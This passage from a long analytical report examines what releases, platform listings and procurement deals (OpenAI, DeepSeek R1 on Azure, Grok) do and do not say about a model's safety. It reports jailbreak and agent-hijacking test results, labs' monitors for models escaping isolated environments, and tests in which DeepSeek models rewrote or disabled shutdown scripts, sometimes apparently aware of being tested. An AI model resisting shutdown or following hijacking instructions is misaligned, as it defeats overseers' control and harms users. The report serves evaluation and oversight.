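Deployers had little chance to catch the change themselves. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it made no special announcement. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. An organisation that had tested ChatGPT earlier that week had nothing to prompt it to test again.

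The quick withdrawal is somewhat reassuring, since a vendor that monitors its product can correct faults its tests missed. Monitoring worked here because the fault was obvious and an enormous number of people could notice it. A model that sometimes misplaced the decimal point in doses for newborns would affect far fewer users, and they might not realise anything was wrong.

### What OpenAI changed

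After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

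Outsiders can see signs that OpenAI kept the last promise. In October 2026, its *Safety* page listed a safety document for an update to two existing models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The page also listed an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra *system card* that covered a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. A deployer that watches for these documents will at least know when to test again.

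Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether testers' unease has ever stopped a launch, because customers see nothing when a company quietly abandons an update. Still, if OpenAI follows its new rules, customers can now infer more about a model's everyday behaviour from its release than they could in April 2025. How much more depends on how bad the test results must be before the company stops a launch.

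### Severe risks and ordinary fitness

Labs have written much more detailed rules for disasters than for everyday faults. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level must have safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that this committee could delay a release until it was satisfied.

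OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's duties for providers of the most capable models. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a risk counts as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

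A wrong dose that kills one patient falls far below that threshold. If the same fault killed one patient at each of 60 clinics over a year, it might still fall below it, because the deaths would probably count as 60 separate incidents. It is sensible for labs to test for weapons risks and leave the checking of doses to others, since nobody else is in a position to test whether a new model can help build a weapon. This becomes a problem only if the clinic thinks the lab's decision to release the model also covered doses.

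Google and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have similar policies. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also concerns catastrophic harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic decided that the model was acceptable with those protections, without having established whether it was dangerous.

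The focus on catastrophic risks is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It describes all 12 as plans for managing catastrophic risks. An airline buying a new aircraft gets much more assurance, because regulators certify the aircraft for carrying passengers as well as against disaster.

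System cards cover more than the frameworks do. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reported tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI's cards often include rates of factual error. When a published test is close to a deployer's own use, its result gives the deployer evidence that the release alone does not.

A model can be released even though it has dangerous abilities. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI went on to sell Astra models because it judged its safeguards sufficient, so its approval applied to the model and safeguards together. A deployer that connects the model to its own files, passwords and internal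 systems is using a somewhat different combination from the one OpenAI approved.

### Staged reviews and safety cases

OpenAI tightened its process after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, the company admitted that its safety rules were out of date and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two models that went on sale in the same year may therefore have met different standards, which a buyer would miss by treating every release as the same kind of evidence.

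OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the new process. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) gives the main steps:

1. During research, the model trains without live internet access. OpenAI has teams of its own models try to escape the isolated environment, and monitors alert security staff and pause the work if a model reaches the internet.
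2. Before employees use the model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
3. Before release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and examines the alerts from employees' use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

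Employees may well find faults that a fixed set of questions would miss, since they give the model real work over many days. But OpenAI's employees are unusual users who presumably do a lot of programming and research, and few of them are summarising a consultation with a frightened parent. Alerts are also a poor way to find ordinary mistakes, because a monitor designed to detect escape attempts isn't designed to flag a wrong dose.

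OpenAI is also working towards *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used them. A good safety case would help a deployer because it has to state what the system is for and under what conditions the argument holds. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Its initial guidelines dealt with whether to continue a training run, which is a different question from whether to use the finished model in a clinic.

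Outside assessors could reduce the need to take a lab's word for all this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring, and the alignment of its models, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. If the assessors publish critical findings, buyers will have better reason to trust OpenAI on these subjects, but the subjects do not include accuracy in a particular trade.

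### Models for selected customers

In 2026 labs also began to keep some of their most capable models off general sale. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair widely used software before attackers had similar tools. The same month OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, and limited it to approved organisations. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

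A buyer could take these decisions as reassurance about the other models on sale. If a lab is known to hold back some models even when this loses it sales, the models it does release presumably passed a test they could have failed. But the lab may have held models back because of particular dangers, in which case its other releases are evidence only about those dangers.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 would be dangerous in the hands of hackers and 300 are unfit for summarising a clinic's visits. The lab catches and withholds 90 of the 100 dangerous ones.

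| What else is true | Released models that are not dangerous in hackers' hands | Released models that are fit for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the lab ignores summaries, and the two faults are unrelated | 99% | 70% |
| The lab ignores summaries, but 90 of the 100 dangerous models would have been fit for the clinic | 99% | 68% |
| The faults are unrelated, and the lab also stops half of the models that are unfit for the clinic | 99% | 82% |

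Without any screening, the two figures would be 90% and 70%. The refusals are therefore strong evidence about hacking in every row. For the clinic, they can make no difference or even be slight evidence against the models that remain, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may also read more carefully. A lab that withholds its most capable models may therefore leave customers with ones that make more mistakes.

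The last row best supports the optimistic reading. A lab that gives up revenue over one danger may be careful in general, and OpenAI did say in 2025 that unreliability could block a launch. But Mythos and GPT-Rosalind were kept from the public because they were useful enough for a malicious user to want them, not because they made too many mistakes in ordinary work. GPT-6.1 Astra could be a counterexample, but the report does not say which standards it had yet to meet. Until a lab describes a model it withheld for being unreliable, a deployer should assume something nearer the first row than the last.

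Labs may also restrict access because they lack the computing power to serve everyone or want to start with the customers who will pay most. A buyer who treats every limited launch as a safety decision will overestimate how strict the lab is.

When a lab chooses who can use a restricted model, it mostly considers whether those customers will use it safely, though approved customers might conclude more from having been considered individually. If OpenAI approves a drug company for GPT-Rosalind, the company learns that OpenAI does not expect it to misuse the model. It still has to find out whether the model's suggestions about the company's own compounds are any good.

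Restrictions can also end for reasons that have little to do with safety. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published the full model that November, after others had built similar models. When a restricted model reaches general sale, a deployer should ask whether its safeguards have improved or competitors have merely built similar models.

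### Right once and right every time

Even a lab that tested its model on the kind of work a clinic does might publish a number that misled the clinic, because developers usually report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how often models are consistently right and found noticeably lower figures.

The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The most lenient measure gives credit if the model succeeds at least once over several tries. The strictest requires it to answer all four variants correctly across repeated tries. Of the 18 models tested, the best five scored like this:

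- 96% to 98% on a single try
- 100% on the lenient measure
- 80.5% to 92.4% on the strict measure, with an average of 85.8%

Some weaker models did far worse, and one fell to 18.6% on the strict measure despite a lenient score close to 100%.

A deployer needs the strict figure because a single-try score doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Imagine two apps that each get 97% of summaries right. The first always fails on the same 3% of cases, perhaps those involving one unusual drug. The second has a 3% chance of failing on any case, at random. If each app attempts every case four times, the first gets 97% of cases right all four times, while the second gets 89% (0.97⁴). The clinic could use the first app once it had found the bad cases, since staff could write those summaries themselves, but they would have to check every summary from the second.

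The leading models look more like the second app. Their perfect scores on the lenient measure suggest that they can do every kind of task in the exam but don't always succeed. This makes them hard to judge by trying them out. If an app is wrong 3% of the time at random, a manager who tries it on ten cases has a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the clinic would need about 300 varied cases in a row without an error, and few free trials cover that many.

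Errors also accumulate when an AI agent works through a task in steps. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with these single-try scores can still fail most long tasks. If each step depends on the last and mistakes go uncorrected, a model that is right 96% of the time at each step will fail more often than not on tasks with 17 or more steps. At 98%, the threshold is 35 steps. Real agents sometimes correct their own errors, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

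The 86% is not an estimate of how a clinic's app would perform. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions whose original version at least one of five models from spring 2026 had answered wrongly, so the exam is harder for AI than everyday work would be. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but an app that summarises conversations may never have to process an image. Extra reasoning time also helped much more with text than with images. However, a doctor's visit is longer and messier than any exam question.

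A deployer can borrow the method. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) took a related approach to mathematics, with problems ranging from single operations to high-school level, and looked for the hardest set on which a model made no mistakes. A clinic could do the same with its own records. It might begin with short visits about one medicine, running each several times with small changes in wording. It could then add interpreters, multiple drugs and children's doses until the app starts to make mistakes. The clinic would then know which visits it could trust the app with, and its staff could write up the rest.

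## DeepSeek R1 in Microsoft's model catalogue

Many organisations rent a model through a cloud platform instead of dealing with the lab that made it. The platform chooses which models to offer, so its customers may rely on whatever checks they think it has made. In late January 2025, Microsoft added R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to the catalogue of its cloud service, Azure. The catalogue then held more than 1,800 models, and DeepSeek had released R1 only about nine days earlier. R1 is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers.

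Listing R1 did not mean that Microsoft approved of how DeepSeek had made it. *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (Foley, 2025) reports that, on the day of the listing, Microsoft and its partner OpenAI claimed DeepSeek might have copied output from ChatGPT.

### The announcement and the catalogue entry

In its announcement, Microsoft told customers that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". *Red teaming* means attacking a system as a hostile user would, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. A tester might ask for malware and, after a refusal, present the same request as part of a novel or split it across several messages. Software can generate thousands of such attempts. Foley quotes Microsoft as calling the red teaming "automated", which may explain how the company fitted it into so few days.

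A model can undergo rigorous red teaming and still do badly. Microsoft gave no results in the announcement and did not say what result would have kept R1 out of the catalogue.

Microsoft was more forthcoming in R1's own catalogue entry, *DeepSeek-R1*, which it last updated in December 2025. It reports that Microsoft and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models". According to Microsoft, R1 seems to have had less of the refinement that makes a model's behaviour safe and appropriate, so it is more likely to produce harmful content and scores lower on safety tests. Microsoft recommends that customers use Azure's content filter and run their own evaluations. It also suggests hiding the reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers, which may be more harmful than the answer itself.

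The two pages are compatible. Microsoft may have tested R1 hard, found it weak, and decided that it was acceptable to offer with a filter and a warning. But a customer who read only the announcement could reasonably have thought that R1 had done well in testing. Customers who followed Microsoft's setup instructions for R1 would have opened the catalogue entry, but its date leaves it unclear whether the warning was there in January, when outside researchers had barely had time to find anything.

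Even in December, the entry had far more detail about R1's abilities than about its safety. It listed 21 benchmark results from DeepSeek in English, Chinese, coding and maths, including 97.3% on a set of maths problems, alongside figures for up to five other models. The "safety evaluations" and "known limitations" sections contained only a note that the provider had not supplied the information. Buyers could not learn from the entry how much less aligned R1 was.

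DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and Microsoft's entry for the new version, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, repeats the warning word for word. A customer cannot tell from the entry whether the new version was no safer or Microsoft simply copied the text.

### Tests by Cisco and the US government

Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, tested R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. Fortune (2025) dates their results to 31 January, within days of the Azure listing. The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each, an algorithm searched for a *jailbreak*, a wording that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The team set R1 to give its least random answers, and people helped check which attacks had worked.

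All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded. According to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, the attacks worked 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and 36% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Futurism reports a rate of 96%, or 48 out of 50, for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Chance could easily explain the difference of two between Llama 3.1 and R1. The test therefore shows that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1, but not that it was worse than every American model. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened R1's safeguards, but the test did not examine that explanation. Cisco also advised companies to buy separate protective software, which it sells.

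The assessment cost less than $50, so a large company would hardly skip a test like this for lack of money, though it might for lack of skilled staff.

A reader's comment under Cisco's post comes close to stating the inference behind implicit certification. The reader pointed out that Nvidia had just "certified this for distribution" and that Amazon was also offering R1. The reader wrote "i have to assume they [Nvidia] were satisfied" about possible attacks, and asked why these companies would promote R1 without mentioning risks as serious as those Cisco had found. The commenter may never have deployed a model, and one comment cannot show how common the assumption is. But the commenter was not seeking compensation, unlike the parents in the Character.AI lawsuits. The comment also shows how a published test can make a person question what they had inferred from a listing.

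On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a broader evaluation comparing R1, the May update and a newer DeepSeek model with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the May update was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. But it still complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

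CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on the May update were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords.

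For many deployers this is the more worrying result. A clinic can probably trust its own staff not to ask for malware, but it cannot control what strangers send to the inbox its agent reads. The ratio alone does not show how large the risk is. The attacks could have succeeded about 12% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 1% against the American models, or about 60% and 5%.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That purpose does not make the figures wrong, and Cisco had found much the same weakness. But CAISI's comparison left out Llama, which had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test.

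### Safeguards in the model and around it

According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models rather than any company's hosted service. Its figures therefore describe the models without a filter like Azure's. A customer who kept the filter on should expect fewer harmful answers, but neither CAISI nor Cisco measured how many fewer.

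CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a different Chinese model, distinguishes two kinds of safeguards. *Model-level safeguards* are refusals that a developer trains into a model, so every copy has them. *System-level safeguards* are separate programs that a host runs alongside the model, for example to screen prompts and answers. Azure's filter is one of these. Somebody who downloads R1 gets its refusals but not the filter, and can remove the refusals with further training or editing.

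Microsoft turns the filter on by default but lets customers opt out, which leaves them with only R1's own refusals. The weaker those refusals are, the more protection customers lose. Suppose a filter stops 80% of the harmful answers a model would otherwise give. Of 100 attacks like Cisco's, 100 would succeed against R1 and 26 against o1 without the filter. With it, about 20 would succeed against R1 and about 5 against o1. Switching the filter off would therefore let through 80 more attacks on R1, but only 21 more on o1. The 80% is invented, and a real filter would not work equally well on every model, but R1 needs the filter more than o1 does.

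Some customers may have good reasons to opt out. A harmful-content filter could interrupt a doctor who is recording a conversation about self-harm or sexual assault. A clinic that keeps the filter on still has to check the doses, because a wrong number does not look like harmful content.

### What testers have found in DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek has replaced the models that Cisco and CAISI tested in 2025. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated a successor, V4 Pro, but published results only on its abilities and cost (CAISI, 2026). CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own benchmark figures implied a gap of about two months. Buyers might keep this discrepancy in mind when a catalogue entry relies on the developer's figures, as R1's does.

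The most detailed source on safety is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the August version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid for the study but had no say over its findings. Concordia AI found the model substantially safer than the April version, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreak attacks that adapted to its responses. System-level guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The model often seemed to know that this was a test, so its behaviour in real use could differ.

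Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes similar work by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, on a smaller model called V4.1 Flash. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Deployers write many of these instructions, so two companies using the same model could see very different behaviour.

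In the week after its release on 17 October, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Fangcun's results came out after that, so the developers who used the model that week cannot have relied on them, though some may have run their own tests.

DeepSeek's models seem to have become safer since R1, but the testers used different methods each time, so nobody can calculate the improvement from these figures. Like the labs' own safety frameworks, the tests left out everyday mistakes, such as getting a customer's refund wrong.

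### What a listing means

Catalogues differ in who chooses the models and who stands behind them:

| Kind of listing | Who chooses the model | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the platform itself, as R1 is on Azure | The platform | The platform runs, bills for and supports it |
| Partner model in a platform's catalogue | The partner and the platform together | Mainly the partner, on its own terms |
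| Upload to an open hub such as Hugging Face | Whoever uploads it | Often nobody |

R1 is one of the models that Microsoft calls "Direct from Azure". Microsoft says it selected them for their "market-differentiated capabilities", and it lists their advantages as secure hosting, a single bill, easy switching between models and control over costs. These advantages are useful to a company's IT department, which also has a single supplier to call when something breaks. But secure hosting protects the customer's data and keeps the service running regardless of whether the model's output is safe.

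R1's inclusion in this group also shows that a poor safety result does not necessarily keep a model out. Customers can therefore learn more from the contents of the catalogue entry than from the fact that the model is listed, though they could still learn something from the listing if Microsoft had rejected models that did even worse.

Open hubs offer less assurance. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. Outside security firms scan the files and flag dangerous ones, which often remain available, but no one at Hugging Face examines each upload as Apple's reviewers examine an app.

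Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced what happened to 16,977 models that one of these scanners had flagged. Many of the dangers come from the model's file rather than its answers. Some models come in an older file format that can run hidden commands when a computer loads the model. The researchers found 3,757 of the flagged models (22%) mentioned in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. They also found 419 new models fine-tuned from flagged ones, and 1,239 apps on Hugging Face that referred to flagged models.

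One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. The scanner had never checked most of the 24. A developer who chose one of them would have seen no warning, because the warning was on the original model's page. Similarly, customers using an app built on R1 through Azure could miss any warning in the model's catalogue entry, which they may never see.

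Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 code files that used flagged models. They found no pattern that included a step to check where a model came from or make it safe to load. Some developers had turned on a setting that lets code downloaded with a model run on their machines.

The study shows that a public warning often fails to reach the people who use a model, but it does not show that thousands of companies ignored one. The flagged model with the most mentions is a dummy that Hugging Face made for testing software, and a mention in public code does not prove that anyone runs the model. Some developers may also have written their code before the scanner flagged anything. The study cannot show whether users assumed that a model on a popular hub must be safe or never thought about it.

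### Why American companies chose Chinese models

A congressional investigation provides better evidence of some deployers' reasoning. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. In an earlier letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted the company's public explanation that it used Alibaba's Qwen models because they are "fast and cheap".

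This fits the simpler explanation that companies choose models on price and performance. Not all of the companies were careless. The committees reviewed internal evaluation records, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. But the chairmen were mainly concerned with national security and dependence on China, so they had less reason to ask why a company had tested as much or as little as it did. A company under investigation would also be unlikely to volunteer that it had assumed a model was safe.

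Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. This removes one of the better reasons to trust a release, which is that a vendor loses money when its product fails. Airbnb uses Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bad summaries might hurt Alibaba's reputation, but Alibaba would not lose a paying customer, and Airbnb would have no contract with it to enforce.

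The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations would miss. They have a reason to stress this danger because they are campaigning for American alternatives, and the same worry applies to any model whose training outsiders cannot inspect. Their point about local evaluations is still fair, because these find only the faults that their test cases trigger. A company may therefore discover a serious problem long after it has built its systems around a model. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one of its Chinese models, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

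## Grok in the app stores and in United States federal procurement

By early 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was available in both major app stores, in Microsoft's cloud catalogue and through a US government purchasing agreement, yet the same government kept it off one of its own platforms. Buyers can therefore be misled if they treat each additional place that offers a model as further evidence that it is safe.

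### A planned offer falls through

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other federal agencies. In 2025 it began making agreements directly with technology companies under its OneGov programme, and its staff met xAI's representatives on 4 June. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes an xAI service agreement on a reseller's website that included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The approval probably concerned the contract's wording, because the document seemed to contain changes that government customers often ask for, but a buyer could easily have taken it for approval of Grok itself.

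In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made conspiratorial comments about people with Jewish surnames. Someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologised and blamed a software update. That same month, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, as it did to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

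WIRED reported in August that GSA had planned to include xAI in OneGov but had dropped the offer. Two of WIRED's sources believed the antisemitic remarks were the reason. GSA did not confirm this, and Musk had also fallen out with President Trump, so there may have been other reasons.

That August, GSA launched USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several companies. Grok was not among them at launch. GSA warned people not to read a model's absence as "exclusion or a final determination". It was less cautious about what a model's presence might imply, and described its mission as ensuring that every AI tool the government deploys meets the highest standards of security and reliability.

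### How GSA tests a model

GSA had by then set up an AI safety team. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the team's work in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The team runs each model through fixed sets of tests for performance, resistance to attacks and hate speech. A safety board then uses the results to decide whether the "model family", a group of related models from one developer, meets its standards.

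The team tests each model without a system prompt, then with an ordinary one, and then with what Whitman called a negative one, presumably written to bring out bad behaviour. Testing with different system prompts is well suited to Grok because its July outburst seems to have come from its system prompt, and an agency may not see the instructions that xAI adds.

Whitman said that Grok 3's arrival on Microsoft's Azure gave GSA a way to study the model. He stressed that his staff were measuring it and had not put it to use. GSA thus did not treat the listing as a substitute for testing.

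Approving whole families of models saves work, but it applies test results to models the team may never have tested. Other agencies could judge this risk if they had the results. An article in Lawfare points out that the results are not public.

### Forty-two cents per agency

On 25 September 2025, GSA announced an agreement with xAI that let any federal agency use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 18 months for a total of $0.42. The offer was valid until March 2027. According to GSA, xAI would also provide engineers, training and an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking the security of cloud services. The phrase "upgrade path" suggests that the 42-cent version was not yet aligned with FedRAMP.

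GSA had tested Grok before it signed. In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an official said that the safety team had tried to reproduce the July remarks in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for systematic bias and tried to find the cause. The office of GSA's chief data officer then concluded that Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines. The official's account does not mention tests of Grok 4 Fast, a newer model, or explain the guidelines. An agency would need to know the guidelines because the conclusion applies only to uses that follow them.

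GSA's announcement focused on price, speed and access and did not mention the testing. Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* nevertheless reported that the administration had approved Grok "for official government use for every agency", and Bloomberg Government ran a similar headline, *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. Both outlets treated a pricing agreement as a decision that Grok was fit for government use. A federal purchasing officer would be less likely to make this mistake, but the managers and staff who ask for the product may base their view of it on the news.

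The low price may discourage scrutiny, because large purchases attract reviews and a 42-cent licence is very unlikely to. Cisco tested DeepSeek's R1 for just under $50, and a similar test would cost more than a hundred times as much as the licence.

### Apple's private warning

In January 2026, users of X had Grok produce sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites researchers' estimate that Grok had made more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children.

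On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. Both companies' rules gave grounds for removal. CyberScoop reported that Google requires apps to prohibit content that facilitates child abuse, and that Apple reserves the right to act against anything "offensive" or "just plain creepy". *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Wyden's office, quotes the senators' warning that inaction would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" about the safety of their stores. Apple had relied on such claims in its case against Epic Games.

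The apps stayed in the App Store, and Apple made no public comment. It did reply to the senators on 30 January, in a letter that NBC News obtained and published in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* sets out Apple's account:

1. Apple found that both apps broke its guidelines and told the developers to produce a plan for moderating content.
2. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough".
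3. It then reviewed new versions of both apps. It found that X had largely fixed its violations but rejected Grok again, and warned that it might remove the app.
4. After more changes, it approved a later version of Grok.

Apple's check was therefore stronger than outsiders could tell. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) credits Apple with instigating xAI's changes. How much Apple contributed is uncertain, because California's attorney general had also demanded that xAI stop, and regulators in several countries had begun inquiries.

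Grok remained available in the App Store throughout that month, but this meant only that Apple had not yet carried out its threat to remove the app. The listing did not show that Apple had found Grok in violation, rejected its updates or made that threat.

Removal would not have been clear evidence of danger either. The senators complained that both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, although using those apps was lawful.

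Apple approved the final version because it had "substantially improved", but that was in comparison with a very bad starting point. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, NBC News found in April that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people without their consent. NBC found far fewer than in January, but still documented dozens of cases within a month where users had put women into towels or tight costumes. X replied that it strictly prohibits explicit deepfakes and the undressing of real people, and listed safeguards including prompt filters, continuous monitoring and frequent model updates.

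### On sale to agencies, but missing from USAi

Grok had meanwhile fared less well in the government's own tests. Agencies could buy the model for 42 cents, but on 27 February The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that GSA had kept it off USAi largely because of safety concerns.

GSA officials had recently received instructions to put xAI's logo on USAi. The site displayed the logo but offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta. An employee who saw the logo could have concluded that Grok had passed GSA's checks, but Grok was missing mainly because of concerns those checks had raised.

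A GSA team had also circulated a report on Grok to the agency's leaders. It found that the safety failures extended beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to do what people asked when it had no extra safeguards.

This does not necessarily contradict the September 2025 conclusion, which allowed agencies to use Grok 4 only within certain guidelines. GSA might reasonably set a lower standard for a price agreement, which leaves each agency to add safeguards, than for a platform that gives employees direct access to a model. But an agency that saw only the agreement would not have known that it needed to add those safeguards.

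Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates models, had followed its procedures for xAI and was determined "to keep it on schedule". He probably meant the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's list of contracts that agencies can buy from. If so, he was defending Grok's place on that list, not explaining its absence from USAi. xAI did not respond to the newspaper.

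The Pentagon was moving faster and reportedly agreed in February to let xAI into classified systems, although the National Security Agency had found in November 2024 that Grok raised security concerns that Anthropic's Claude did not. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had left that month, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the Pentagon was excited to have xAI on board.

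Contract terms seem to have mattered a good deal. The Pentagon wanted to use models in all lawful scenarios, which xAI accepted and Anthropic refused. By May the administration had blacklisted Claude. The security agency's review was more than a year old and covered an earlier Grok, so it cannot show which model was safer in 2026. But an agency would be wrong to assume that the Pentagon simply picked the model that did best in testing. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process.

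### Few agencies took up the offer

Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined the government's inventory of AI uses for 2025. More than 400 entries named a vendor, and they divided as follows:

| Vendor or model | Uses in the inventory |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, including through Microsoft Copilot | 234 |
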